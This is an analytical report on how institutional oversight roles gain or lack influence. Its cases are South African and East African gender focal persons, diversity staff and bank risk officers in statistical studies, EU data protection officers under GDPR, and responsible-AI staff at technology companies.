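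The Commission for Gender Equality's own staff also saw "pockets of success", often under strong leaders. In Limpopo and KwaZulu-Natal, they had worked with premiers' offices and focal persons to begin drafting provincial gender policies. All of this comes from people involved in the work, and the Commission did not compare results in these places with those elsewhere. Most of the examples depended on a particular minister or senior official, so focal persons elsewhere could not count on the same treatment.

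The Commission recommended that focal persons deal only with gender and that departments move their gender units to the director-general's office, or to another office from which they can influence policy directly. Respondents said their work became harder the further they were from the director-general, but very few national units reported to one, so there was little to compare. Commission staff observed that provinces made more progress where individual departments outside the premier's office had well-established gender units. UN gender units face a similar choice between being close to the leadership and being close to the programmes.

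The Office on the Status of Women had already recommended in 2000 that gender focal persons be placed in the director-general's office, and departments that ignored this advice for more than twenty years could continue to ignore it.

### Why nobody enforced the rule

Under the framework, directors-general must ensure that gender work has resources. One interviewee said the director-general decided where to put the focal person, who had moved from human resources to special projects and diversity. The director-general was therefore the official best placed to follow the recommendation, and somebody else would have had to hold them to account for ignoring it.

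Ministers and the Cabinet had the authority to do so. The framework asks Cabinet committees to ensure that the government carries out the policy, but specifies no penalty for a department that does not. The Department of Women, Youth and Persons with Disabilities later took over the national coordinating role from the Office on the Status of Women. Respondents told the Commission for Gender Equality that their dealings with this department consisted mostly of reporting to it. The department issued a further plan for cooperation, the *National Gender Machinery Coordination Framework* (2020). Two years later, respondents said that the national forum where focal persons used to meet was no longer active.

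Parliament could have applied public pressure. In 2013 and again in 2023, the Commission recommended that the responsible parliamentary committee hold hearings with it to question institutions that had no focal person or equivalent. These hearings would have exposed missing posts, but a department that had given the role to an assistant director would not have had to appear.

The constitution empowers the Commission to "monitor, investigate, research, educate, lobby, advise, and report". It can also try to settle disputes by mediation, conciliation and negotiation. The Commission for Gender Equality's *KZN Employment Equity report launch* describes how eight employers in the province of KwaZulu-Natal, including Unilever, the police and the provincial legislature, appeared before the Commission in November 2009 for an inquiry into gender equality at work. In August 2013 the Commission met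 them again and asked what they had done about its recommendations. Such meetings can embarrass an employer, but the Commission's own officials said it lacked the power to punish non-compliance.

Department officials told the Commission for Gender Equality that ignoring the 2013 recommendations had brought no consequences and that ignoring the new study would bring none either. By contrast, European regulators can fine an organisation that fails to appoint a required data protection officer.

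South Africa came close to adopting a stronger rule. In November 2013 the South African Government (2013) published a bill on women's empowerment and gender equality, with a clause on "Gender Units and compliance" and a chapter on enforcement. Another government version of the bill provided for reviews by the minister and had a clause on failure to comply. But in 2025 South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC, 2025) wrote that the country had no overarching legislation to compel enforceable action on gender equality.

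Gender units did not report an urgent need for a new law, and a Commission official argued that existing law already allowed departments to work together. This is a good argument where departments are willing to act but have failed to coordinate. It is weaker for a department that has kept its focal person at assistant director level, because that department has already declined to follow existing policy, which recommends a higher rank.

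In January 2026 the Commission for Gender Equality published its *Gender Mainstreaming Audit Tool* (2026), a method for examining institutions. Audits could help with budgets and workloads, which departments often could not describe. They would help less with rank, because a post's grade is among the easiest conditions to check and the Commission had known since 2013 that the grades were too low. No one outside the department could impose consequences for appointing someone at too low a grade.

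### Focal persons without a written rule

The gender focal person role depended on individual supporters and foreign donors at Uganda's National Agricultural Research Organisation and the Rwanda Agricultural Board. Mangheni, Musiimenta, Boonabaana and colleagues (2021) studied both research bodies in *The Genesis and Performance of Gender Focal Person Structures*. They interviewed managers, researchers and focal persons at headquarters and regional institutes.

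Managers mostly chose focal persons informally. One director picked a technician who mixed with almost everyone, including fishermen. Another focal person got the role through a former executive director who had been a mentor. In Rwanda, the national focal person selected colleagues partly by asking men at a workshop whether they could help their wives cook, and 90 per cent said no.

Without a clear mandate, focal persons had different ideas of the job. National focal persons expected those at the institutes to work on technical research and report to them. The institute focal persons described helping staff who could not pay their children's school fees, encouraging others to get treatment for HIV, and telling new female employees about the expected dress code. One said they sometimes had to be reminded that they were a focal person.

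Donors could make scientists pay attention to gender, at least briefly. A Ugandan focal person told Mangheni and colleagues that scientists asked for her advice only after donors had queried their workplans, and then wanted her to add gender to activities they had already designed. The World Bank, which funded the organisation's work, kept noting that gender had not been addressed, but its comments came too late to shape the research and evidently did not change how scientists planned the next project. She had since lost interest in helping because she had no formal appointment.

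Little kept the work going when donors were not asking about it. Several people in Rwanda said gender had no specific budget, and one focal person used money from other projects. Staff also had little career incentive to continue, because their appraisals and promotions depended on their main jobs.

According to the Commission for Gender Equality's summary of the research, making the role permanent would have required its champions and donors to negotiate a place for it in the regular organisation. It would also have required adequate staff and money from national budgets, and a system for holding people accountable. A Rwandan focal person wanted a simpler change first, a written order from the director-general requiring every project to include gender, instead of informal encouragement.

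A written instruction might have helped the Ugandan and Rwandan focal persons, but South Africa's experience suggests it would not have been enough. South Africa's framework gave the Commission a standard for judging departments, which the focal persons in Uganda and Rwanda lacked. But it came without separate funding or a penalty for noncompliance, and many South African focal persons also ended up with unrelated duties and no budget of their own.

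## Bank risk officers and company diversity staff: the statistical evidence

Most of the evidence on gender focal points is self-reported, so it cannot show whether giving them more time or a higher rank would have changed decisions.

Researchers can compare two other roles, company diversity staff and bank risk officers, with measured results. Larger American employers report the race and sex of their managers to the federal government every year. Researchers can use these reports to check whether companies with diversity staff ended up with a different mix of managers. Listed banks publish their accounts and have daily share prices, so researchers can also check whether banks with powerful risk officers lost less in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

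### Companies that already care

Suppose that 100 banks enter a crisis. Fifty are cautious and will each lose 2 per cent of their value, and fifty are bold and will each lose 10 per cent. Risk officers have no effect on these losses, but cautious banks are more likely to want a senior one, so 40 of them appoint one and only 10 of the bold banks do. The banks with a senior risk officer then lose 3.6 per cent on average, and the others lose 8.4 per cent. Someone who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that a senior risk officer more than halves a bank's losses.

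This is the selection problem, which arises because organisations choose whether to create a role, and their reasons may also affect the result. The same problem makes it hard to tell whether the UN's focal points caused the rise in women's share of posts.

Researchers often address this problem by comparing each organisation with itself before and after it creates the role. This method, called fixed-effects analysis, removes the influence of everything about the organisation that stays the same. In the example, a cautious bank loses 2 per cent with or without the officer, so the apparent benefit disappears. But the method fails if something else about the bank changes at the same time. A bold bank might hire a cautious chief executive who appoints a senior risk officer and also sells the riskiest loans. Its expected loss falls from 10 to 2 per cent, and a researcher using this method would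 wrongly credit the officer with all eight points.

### Diversity staff in 708 workplaces

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, matched federal reports from 708 private workplaces, covering 1971 to 2002, with interviews about their personnel policies. The typical interviewee was a human resources manager who had worked there for 11 years. The researchers asked when the workplace had adopted each of seven measures.

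Three of these measures assign responsibility to someone: affirmative action plans, full-time diversity staff, and diversity committees with members from different departments. In an affirmative action plan, the employer compares its workforce with the labour market and sets goals, and federal rules require it to name an officer to pursue them. Diversity training is meant to reduce managers' bias, as are evaluations that judge managers partly on their diversity record. Networking and mentoring programmes are meant to help women and minority employees who lack contacts.

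The results are in odds, the share of managers who belong to a group divided by the share who do not. If 20 of 100 managers are white women, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The table shows the percentage by which the odds changed, on average, over the years a measure was in place.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9 | No clear change | +4 |
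| Diversity committee | +19 | +27 | +12 |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11 | +13 | +14 |
| Diversity training | No clear change | −7 | No clear change |
| Diversity evaluations of managers | +6 | No clear change | −8 |
| Networking programmes | +8 | No clear change | −9 |
| Mentoring programmes | No clear change | +24 | No clear change |

Only committees and full-time staff improved the odds for all three groups. The gains were modest in absolute terms. In the average workplace that set up a committee, white women's share of managers rose from 23.0 to 26.2 per cent and black women's from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent. The federal reports put every manager above first-line supervisor into one category, so the figures show who entered management but not who reached the top.

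The success of committees is somewhat surprising, since their members have other jobs and meet only occasionally. Kalev and colleagues suggest that committees lead people from different parts of the company to take responsibility for the goal. A committee member who runs a department can change how it hires, while a UN focal point can only advise whoever runs the department.

The measures aimed at bias and isolation worked better where the employer had assigned responsibility, although each did so for only one group. Networking programmes lowered the odds for black men by about 16 per cent where nobody was responsible and by about 5 per cent where somebody was. Mentoring raised the odds for black women by about 35 per cent where responsibility was assigned, and had no clear effect elsewhere. However, this part of the analysis treats plans, committees and staff as one category, and plans were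 in place in 42 per cent of the yearly observations, compared with about 5 per cent each for committees and full-time staff. It is therefore weak evidence of what a full-time officer adds to a training or mentoring programme.

Outside pressure also mattered. After a discrimination lawsuit, the odds rose by about 15 per cent for white women and by 3 to 5 per cent for black women and black men. The rise for white women was larger than the one after the appointment of full-time staff. Federal compliance reviews raised the odds by about 8 per cent for white women and black men. South Africa's gender focal persons had no comparable enforcement to support them.

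### Did the staff make the difference?

Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with itself over time, which removes stable differences between workplaces, such as a company's long-standing commitment to equality. Sudden events, such as bad press or a threatened lawsuit, might still lead an employer to hire diversity staff and promote more women at the same time. To account for these, they added markers for the two or three years before each measure began, and the results barely changed. The results also held when they excluded workplaces that never adopted the measure.

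These checks cannot rule out the possibility that a new chief executive appointed diversity staff and started promoting women in the same year. But such a person would presumably order training too, so if commitment alone explained the results, training should have done about as well as staff. Staff might have done better because training is an easy gesture for an uncommitted employer, while a full-time salary is a real expense. That would not easily explain why committees, which need no extra staff, had the largest effects for women. Commitment probably explains part of the gains, but it is hard to see how it could explain the whole pattern.

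The estimates for diversity staff may even be too low. Staff often set up recruitment programmes for women and minorities, but Kalev and colleagues measured the effect of these programmes separately, so part of what staff achieve may be attributed to the programmes. They cite a 1999 study by Edelman and Petterson, which found that equal-opportunity departments did not increase diversity on their own but expanded recruitment programmes, which did.

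The study provides less evidence about how the role depends on authority, resources and time. Kalev and colleagues recorded whether a workplace had diversity staff, but not their rank or budget. Federal rules require an affirmative action officer to have "the authority, resources, support of and access to top management" needed for the job, and employers surely differed in how far they complied. The study also counts only full-time staff, so it doesn't show what someone who spent one day a week on the role would achieve.

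### Measuring a risk officer's authority

David Andrukonis was a risk manager at Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from American lenders. Before the financial crisis he tried to warn senior managers about the dangers of subprime loans but could not restrain those managers. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, cite him as an example of a risk manager with too little power. They set out to measure that power at 72 listed bank holding companies, the parent companies of American banks. Together, these holding companies held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets in 2007.

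From the companies' public filings they built a yearly index for 1994 to 2009. Four of its six components describe the chief risk officer and two describe the board's risk committee:

- whether the bank has a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person is an executive officer
- whether he or she is among the bank's five highest-paid executives
- the officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's
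- whether at least one independent director on the committee has worked in banking or finance
- whether the committee meets more often than the average bank's

A statistical method called principal component analysis sets the weights. It finds the weighted sum of the six components that captures the most variation among banks, so the researchers do not have to decide which component matters most.

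The share of banks with a chief risk officer or an equivalent rose from 40 per cent in 1994 to 96 per cent in 2006, so the title alone no longer distinguished one bank from another. But in 2006 only 57 per cent of banks made that person an executive officer, and only 30 per cent had a risk officer among their five highest-paid executives. At some smaller banks, the chief lending officer was also in charge of risk, and Ellul and Yerramilli counted that person the same as a separate risk officer.

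Pay relative to the chief executive's is a good measure of authority because a company rarely pays a lot for a job it considers unimportant, whereas an impressive title costs it nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli count the risk officer's pay without shares and options, because these could reward an officer for allowing risks. This averaged 31 per cent of the chief executive's total pay. They also cite a 2009 study by Keys and colleagues, which found fewer defaults on mortgages from lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay.

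The measure rests on limited pay data, however. Companies had to disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives, and the risk officer was one of them in about a fifth of the observations. For most other banks, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that the officer earned slightly less than the fifth-highest-paid executive. They argue that this makes an effect harder to find, because it overstates the pay of weak officers. But it also means the ratio of the officer's pay to the chief executive's often reflects how a bank pays its top managers. Paying the chief executive less raises the ratio and may itself lead a bank to take fewer risks. The link between the index and risk held in a smaller sample after the researchers controlled for how strongly the chief executive's pay rewarded risk-taking.

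High pay probably reflects authority that the officer already has. Even with a perfect pay measure, a bank that only raised the salary of an officer whom nobody consults would improve its score and little else.

### Losses in the financial crisis

Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli define as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days in the year. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index, a typical difference between banks, was associated with about 11 per cent lower tail risk and 89 per cent higher return on assets. The second figure looks so large partly because bank profits were low in those years. Ellul and Yerramilli urge caution about the size of these differences because they come from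 a simple comparison of different banks in an unusual period.

Individual banks did not always fit the pattern. Wachovia scored 0.83 before the crisis, above the average of about 0.67, but still had to sell itself to Wells Fargo in 2008. Wells Fargo, which scored 1.27, did fit the pattern, as did Citigroup, which scored 0.48 and needed a government rescue.

It is also unclear what the strong risk officers did to reduce losses. The 2012 version of the study does not support the obvious explanation, that they kept their banks out of mortgage securities. An early draft, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), reported that high-scoring banks held fewer of the riskier kind and traded fewer derivatives. But the largest banks held disproportionately many mortgage securities, and once the 2012 version allowed for that, the link between the index and these holdings shrank by more than half and was no longer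 statistically significant. It also found no clear link with derivatives trading. The officers may have reduced risk in some other way, for example by insisting on better loans, but the selection problem is more pressing because no mechanism has been observed.

### Cautious banks or strong officers?

Ellul and Yerramilli found direct evidence that banks differ in character, as in the example of cautious and bold banks. Banks with heavy losses in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks in the following decade. If they had learned from their losses, they would have strengthened it more than the other banks did, but they did not.

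If a bank's character is stable, though, comparing the bank with itself over time should remove most of that character's influence. When Ellul and Yerramilli did this for 1995 to 2010, an increase of one standard deviation in the index went with a 13 per cent reduction in tail risk, compared with 5 per cent when they compared different banks. For an average bank, this would mean that its share price fell by about 4.1 per cent on its worst days instead of 4.7 per cent.

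Ellul and Yerramilli then tried to account for banks whose appetite for risk changes over time. They predicted each bank's risk management index in later years from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. This method assumes that banks partly follow their peers and that the peers' changes are unrelated to a bank's own appetite for risk. The results pointed in the same direction as before, but those for tail risk were less certain. The second assumption may not hold completely, because banks of similar size often have the same regulators and similar lines of business. Ellul and Yerramilli believe both that strong risk officers restrain risk and that banks change their appetite for risk and their controls together, and they say the two effects are very difficult to separate.

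The researchers split the index into the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight (the risk committee's experience and activity), but their results on which part matters were inconclusive. In the crisis, higher profits were associated mainly with the officer's pay, while lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with good board oversight. Over the longer period, the officer's pay predicted lower tail risk when the researchers compared different banks, but when they compared each bank with itself, only the index as a whole had a significant effect. The conditions may work only in combination, as when an influential officer has a committee that meets often enough to hear from her. Or each part alone may be too crude a measure to show an effect. Either way, the study doesn't show whether a bank should first raise the officer's rank or reform the committee.

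Banks may have had little financial reason to build strong risk management before the crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with higher scores on the risk management index had better share returns only in the crisis years, and by then it was too late to build a strong risk function.

### Reporting to the board

The index does not include the risk officer's reporting line. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined it in a sample of up to 372 American banks. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else, although often this meant only a smaller loss.

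A plausible reason is that the chief executive may favour the plan the risk officer objects to, and an officer who reports only to the chief executive then has nowhere to take the objection. Safety staff at OpenAI could face a similar difficulty, since one executive is to lead both safety and research there.

Aebi and colleagues also looked at common measures of corporate governance, such as board size, board independence and the chief executive's shareholding. Most had no significant relationship with performance in the crisis, and some had a negative one. The advantage of reporting to the board therefore does not look like a by-product of good governance in general. A cautious board could still explain it, because such a board would want to hear from the risk officer directly and would also approve fewer risky loans. The study covers the same crisis as Ellul and Yerramilli's, and probably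 many of the same banks, so together they provide weaker support than two independent tests would.

### Studies that found no benefit, or harm

Bradley, Garven, Law and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Chief Diversity Officers on Diverse Faculty Hiring*, found no clear effect of these officers on hiring at American universities. This may be because departments largely choose their own academic staff, while the diversity officer works in the central administration. Kalev and colleagues mention that departments now advertise their posts openly, but that department heads still ask friends for suggestions. A high rank in the central administration would give an officer little influence over those conversations.

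The evidence on risk officers is mixed too. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, linked the appointment of chief risk officers at American banks to larger holdings of new and risky derivatives. One of their explanations is that trading-desk managers watched their own risks less closely once the bank had an officer to do it. The reverse seems to happen in diversity committees, where managers take on responsibility themselves. Pernell and colleagues studied the appointment of an officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured the strength of the whole risk function, so both results could be right. A bank that appoints a risk officer without much authority may end up with more risk than a bank with no risk officer, if its traders assume that someone else is now watching the risks.

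## Data protection officers in the European Union

Banks largely decide how much authority a risk officer gets. Employers in the European Union have less freedom with their data protection officers, who monitor how an organisation handles personal data (information about identifiable people). Articles 37 to 39 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, set out who must appoint an officer, how the employer must treat that person, and what the officer does. Every member state has a data protection authority that can enforce these rules with fines.

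By 2023, more than 700,000 organisations had registered a data protection officer, according to industry research cited in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). The report was published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities work together.

### Who must appoint an officer

The GDPR distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A hospital that keeps patient records is a controller, and the company that stores them on its servers is a processor. Under Article 37, either must appoint an officer in three cases:

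- it is a public authority or body (courts are exempt in their judicial work)
- its core activities require regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale
- its core activities consist of processing sensitive data, such as health records, or data on criminal convictions on a large scale

The word "core" excludes much routine data processing. Almost every employer keeps records of sick leave, for example, but this is rarely its main business. By contrast, the EDPB's *Data Protection Officer*, a guide for small businesses, explains that a company whose main business is website analytics and help with targeted advertising must appoint an officer.

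Member states may require officers in more cases. Germany, for example, also requires one at companies where at least 20 people regularly work with personal data on computers. Any other organisation may appoint an officer voluntarily, but it must then follow the same rules on the officer's tasks and position. The EDPB therefore advises organisations to keep the title for people whose job matches the legal description.

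The officer may be an employee or an outside contractor, and several organisations may share one.

### What Article 38 promises

Article 38 covers most of the formal conditions, though it leaves some of them vague.

| Condition | What the employer must do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Involve the officer "properly and in a timely manner" in all data protection issues | How early is timely |
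| Resources | Provide what the officer needs to do the tasks and keep up expert knowledge | Hours, staff and money |
| Independence | Give no instructions on how to carry out the tasks | Whether to follow the advice |
| Dismissal protection | Not dismiss or penalise the officer for performing the tasks | Dismissal for other reasons |
| Reporting line | Let the officer report directly to the highest management | How often, and in what form |
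| Dual roles | Ensure that other duties cause no conflict of interest | Which duties conflict |

The ban on instructions protects the content of the officer's advice. A chief executive may ask the officer to review a new customer database but may not tell the officer to conclude that it is lawful.

Unlike the UN's rule for gender focal points, the GDPR does not specify how much working time a data protection officer must have for the role. A single figure would make little sense for both a village council and a large insurer. But without one, an officer who gets one day a week has to show that the work needs more time, rather than simply cite a required minimum.

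### What the officer may do

Article 39 requires the officer to advise the organisation and its staff on data protection law, monitor compliance, and cooperate with the authority as its contact point. Monitoring includes training and audits. The officer also advises on data protection impact assessments, which are written analyses a controller must complete before using personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk.

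Suppose a city wants to install cameras that recognise faces. The city has to assess the risks and ask its data protection officer for advice. The officer may write that the plan is unlawful and take this view to the city's leadership. But the leadership can still install the cameras, because the officer has no right to veto or delay the decision. If the cameras turn out to be illegal, the city is responsible. Thomas Helbing's *Data Protection Officer (Articles 37-39 GDPR)* describes the officer as monitoring and advising without bearing responsibility for data protection.

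### Leistritz: dismissal for another reason

Leistritz AG, a German company, employed a woman identified in court papers as LH as both head of legal affairs and data protection officer. In July 2018 it gave her notice and said it was outsourcing her roles in a restructuring, according to Wiggin's *Court of Justice of European Union rules on national laws*. The GDPR forbids employers to dismiss data protection officers for performing their tasks, but Leistritz gave a different reason. German law is stricter and allows an employer to end an officer's employment only for just cause. The German courts held that a restructuring did not qualify.

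Leistritz appealed, and Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether a member state may protect officers more strongly than the GDPR does. In *Leistritz* (2022), the CJEU allowed the stricter German rule, provided it does not undermine the GDPR's aims. A national law could not, for example, force a company to keep an officer who lacks the necessary qualifications or neglects their duties.

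The case shows that the European protection is narrow on its own, because it depends on the employer's motive, which is hard to prove. An officer who objects to a project in March and loses the job in a restructuring in June has to show that the two are connected. Under the German rule, the employer has to justify the dismissal whatever its motive.

### X-FAB Dresden: which jobs conflict

The other case concerned an employee of the chipmaker X-FAB Dresden, known as FC, who chaired its works council, the elected body that represents employees. In June 2015 the company, its parent and the parent's other German subsidiaries each appointed him as their data protection officer, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *CJEU rules on dismissal of a data protection officer under the GDPR* (2023). The companies later removed him at the request of the data protection authority of Thuringia,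 a German state, according to Reed Smith's *CJEU rules on DPO conflicts of interest under the GDPR*. FC sued to keep the role, and X-FAB argued that his two positions risked a conflict of interest.

Under the CJEU's *X-FAB Dresden* (2023) judgment, a data protection officer may have other duties, but a conflict of interest exists if those duties involve deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. The officer would then have to check his or her own decisions. National courts must assess each case individually, considering factors such as the organisation's structure and internal policies. In June 2023, Germany's Federal Labour Court decided that chairing a works council was incompatible with being a data protection officer, because a works council decides which staff data to request and how to use it. X-FAB had therefore been entitled to remove FC, who held both positions,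 as data protection officer.

Under this test, most senior managers cannot be data protection officers. Matheson's *Two hats, many clashes* gives chief operating officers and chief technology officers as common examples of the conflict, and the EDPB adds chief executives, finance chiefs and heads of department. A specialist who advises on other subjects but doesn't decide how to use personal data can usually hold the role. The same distinction applies to individual tasks, so the officer may advise on an impact assessment but should not carry it out for the controller. An outside law firm may serve as officer but should not also defend the same client in court over data protection.

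A similar rule for AI developers would not let one executive lead research and also be the independent check on it.

### Fines

An organisation that breaks the rules on data protection officers risks a fine of up to 10 million euros or, if it is a company, 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Actual fines have been much smaller. In April 2020 the Belgian authority fined a company 50,000 euros because its data protection officer also headed the compliance, risk management and audit departments, and so decided how they used personal data.

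In 2022 the Dutch authority fined the country's tax administration 3.7 million euros over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The fine included 450,000 euros for waiting more than a year before asking the data protection officer for advice on the list's risks. The officer's position was only one part of that case, and according to the EDPB, the Dutch authority had not issued any decision solely about an officer by the end of 2023.

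Authorities more often pursue violations they can see from outside the organisation. France ordered 22 municipalities to appoint an officer in May 2022, and Portugal fined local governments and other public bodies that had none. Late consultation of an officer is harder to establish, because the authority has to reconstruct when the organisation made its decision. Still, the Czech authority found after an audit that the Ministry of Foreign Affairs had broken the rules on involving its officer and providing resources. In some countries the authority cannot fine public bodies, although they must always have an officer.

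### The inquiry of 2023

In 2023, 25 authorities investigated whether officers had the position the law requires. Most used a common questionnaire. The authorities contacted 61,962 organisations and officers and received 17,490 answers, 15,108 from organisations and 2,382 from officers.

Organisations had an obvious reason to present themselves well, as the EDPB acknowledges. The table compares their answers with those of the officers.

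| Answer | Organisations | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| The officer can spend over 90 per cent of working hours on the role | 35% | 22% |
| The organisation always consults the officer on data protection issues | 28% | 21% |
| The officer always has sufficient information | 55% | 40% |
| The organisation follows the officer's opinions very well | 61% | 47% |

Most authorities questioned only the officers or only the organisations, so the two groups came largely from different countries. Differences in candour therefore do not fully explain the gap between the columns. The figures are averages of national results, so a country with ten answers counts as much as one with 10,257.

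*Time.* In the median country, 46 per cent of officers worked full time. About a quarter of the officers who answered could spend at most a fifth of their hours on the role, no more than the UN's one day a week. Outside contractors also ran short of time if they took on too many clients. Some organisations now give their officers tasks under the EU's newer digital laws, including the AI Act, adding to their workload.

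Officers in public bodies were worse off for money and staff than those in private organisations. Where authorities questioned only private organisations, an average of 91 per cent of respondents considered the officer's resources sufficient, compared with 66 per cent where authorities questioned only public bodies. Some of the private-sector results came from formal investigations, in which respondents tended to give more favourable answers. But Belgium surveyed both sectors in the same way and also found a large gap, with 61 per cent of public-sector respondents reporting insufficient resources, compared with 33 per cent of private-sector respondents. Only 27 per cent of officers in the public sector had a budget, compared with 57 per cent in the private sector.

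*Deputies.* The GDPR does not require data protection officers to have a deputy. Among officers, 36 per cent in the public sector and 56 per cent in the private sector had one. Without a deputy, there may be nobody available to review a project while the officer is ill or on holiday.

*Dual roles.* On average, 21 per cent of respondents said their officer took part in decisions on processing personal data, which the X-FAB judgment warns against. Thirty-six per cent said the officer drafted or carried out impact assessments. In seven countries, more than a fifth of respondents placed the officer in the highest management. Officers at that level may be too senior to check decisions independently, a different problem from that of South Africa's gender focal persons, most of whom rank too low to influence decisions.

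*Access to top management.* Most commonly, the officer was expected to report to the highest management once or twice a year (45 per cent of respondents). Seventeen per cent expected no such reports, although the law requires a direct reporting line. One authority found organisation charts with only a dotted line between the officer and top management, and a solid line to a lower-level manager.

The EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) called the results "encouraging" overall but said too many officers still lacked the means to do their job. Ten national authorities found the results broadly satisfactory, while four considered awareness and compliance low or insufficient.

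The Confederation of European Data Protection Organisations (CEDPO), which brings together officers' associations, found similar problems a year later. In its *DPO Survey 2024 Results Report*, 52 per cent of respondents said that officers reported to the highest level only once or twice a year. However, 82 per cent said they could freely contact the board or senior management, so few formal reports do not necessarily mean poor access. In December 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, issued new guidance for their officers on dismissal, direct reporting and conflicts of interest under a parallel regulation (EDPS 2025).

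### Does the officer change decisions?

The four tests of a symbolic role give a mixed result. Officers often see decisions in time, but not always. About a quarter of respondents to the 2023 inquiry said that the organisation consulted its officer in fewer than half of the relevant cases. The CEDPO survey appears to show policy-practice decoupling, since 89 per cent of respondents said that internal policies required consultation but only 56 per cent said that it took place.

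It is harder to tell whether officers have changed any decisions. Most respondents said organisations followed the officer's opinions well or very well, and hardly any said poorly. But an organisation may be following advice to do what it would have done anyway, and an officer who expects resistance may ask for less. The inquiry did not trace individual projects to see what the advice had changed.

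The promise of resources for data protection officers is too vague for outsiders to test. In the median country, fewer than half of the officers who had a budget managed it themselves. One authority warned that officers who do not control their budget might hesitate to criticise their employer for fear of cuts.

Few officers seem to be openly punished for objecting. Depending on the country, between 0 and 4.35 per cent of respondents reported that an officer had been dismissed or penalised for doing the job. These figures are probably too low, since most answers came from employers and the questionnaire would have missed officers who had already left. They are also little guide to how many officers avoid trouble by not objecting. In the median country, 14 per cent of respondents said that the officer received instructions on how to do the job, which the GDPR forbids.

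### Is advice enough without a veto?

A data protection officer without a veto might be weak, because managers can hear the officer's objection and proceed anyway, and they do not always have to explain why. In the median country, only 35 per cent of respondents said that the organisation always recorded its reasons for departing from the officer's advice. In the 2024 survey, 39 per cent said that it rarely or never did so.

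But a veto would create the conflict of interest that the X-FAB judgment describes. An officer who approves each project helps to decide how the organisation uses personal data, and so cannot check that decision independently. Managers might also take less care if they could leave the matter to the officer, as seems to have happened at some banks.

The GDPR gives the data protection authority, rather than the officer, the power to stop a project. If an impact assessment shows a high risk that the controller cannot reduce, the controller must consult the authority before processing begins, and the authority can prohibit it. Ignoring the officer is also riskier when the advice is in writing, because the authority considers whether a violation was intentional or negligent when it sets a fine, and a manager who has read a clear warning can hardly claim not to have known.

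This is a good argument for leaving out the veto, but it holds only if there is a written record and the authority reads it. The controller writes the impact assessment, and if the assessment understates the risk, the authority may never hear of the project. An officer can raise the matter with the authority, but then has to go on working for the same employer. The GDPR would be stronger if it required organisations to record every decision to reject the officer's advice, with reasons. Management would still make the decision, and the authority would have a record to inspect.

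### Proposals to reduce the duty

In 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to simplify the EU's digital laws. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position in October 2026. The GDPR changes listed in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) cover matters such as pseudonymised data, excessive requests for information and data breach reporting, but not the data protection officer's role. Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

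The duty to appoint an officer is under more pressure in Germany, where the officers' professional association, BvD, has protested against a proposal to abolish it. Germany can abolish only its own additional duty, since Article 37 is European law. In its *Stellungnahme zur Streichung der DSB Benennung* (2025), BvD argues that companies would still have all their other data protection duties but would have to meet them without independent expertise. In July 2026, it responded to a government paper by calling for any changes to be made at EU level (BvD, 2026). BvD's members have jobs at stake, but it is correct that the other duties would remain, so a company would save money only if it could meet them more cheaply without an officer.

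Abolishing the German duty to appoint an officer would also weaken dismissal protection for officers whom companies chose to keep, because German law requires just cause for dismissal only where the appointment is compulsory. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 22 June 2022, C-534/20, Leistritz* notes that Leistritz had to appoint an officer under German law but not under Article 37 of the GDPR. Without the German duty, someone in LH's position would have only the GDPR's protection and would have to prove that the restructuring was a pretext.

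## Responsible-AI staff in technology companies

Technology companies employ people to prevent harm from AI products, such as a recruitment tool that ranks women below equally qualified men. Companies call this work responsible AI, AI ethics or, where it overlaps with stopping abuse on a platform, trust and safety. Unlike data protection officers, who can cite the GDPR when their employer ignores them, these staff for years had little law of their own to cite. They are the industry's closest equivalent to the UN's gender focal points, because they have to persuade product teams (the engineers and managers who build and release a product) and many of them do this alongside another job.

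### Microsoft's champions

Microsoft combines a central office with part-time advocates in other parts of the company. According to Microsoft, the Office of Responsible AI handles governance, legal questions and public policy, and gives guidance on sensitive uses of AI. Leaders of key engineering and field teams nominate the advocates, called "Responsible AI Champs". The Champs advise in addition to their full-time roles, and Microsoft describes their task as informing decision-makers "instead of policing".

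The World Economic Forum's *How global tech companies can champion ethical AI* (2020) lists five duties for champions: raising awareness in their teams, helping those teams apply the required practices, advising leaders on benefits and possible harms, escalating questions and sensitive uses, and building a wider community of advocates. Only escalation comes close to decision-making authority. A champion whose team wants to sell facial recognition to a police force can escalate the question, but none of the five duties includes stopping the sale.

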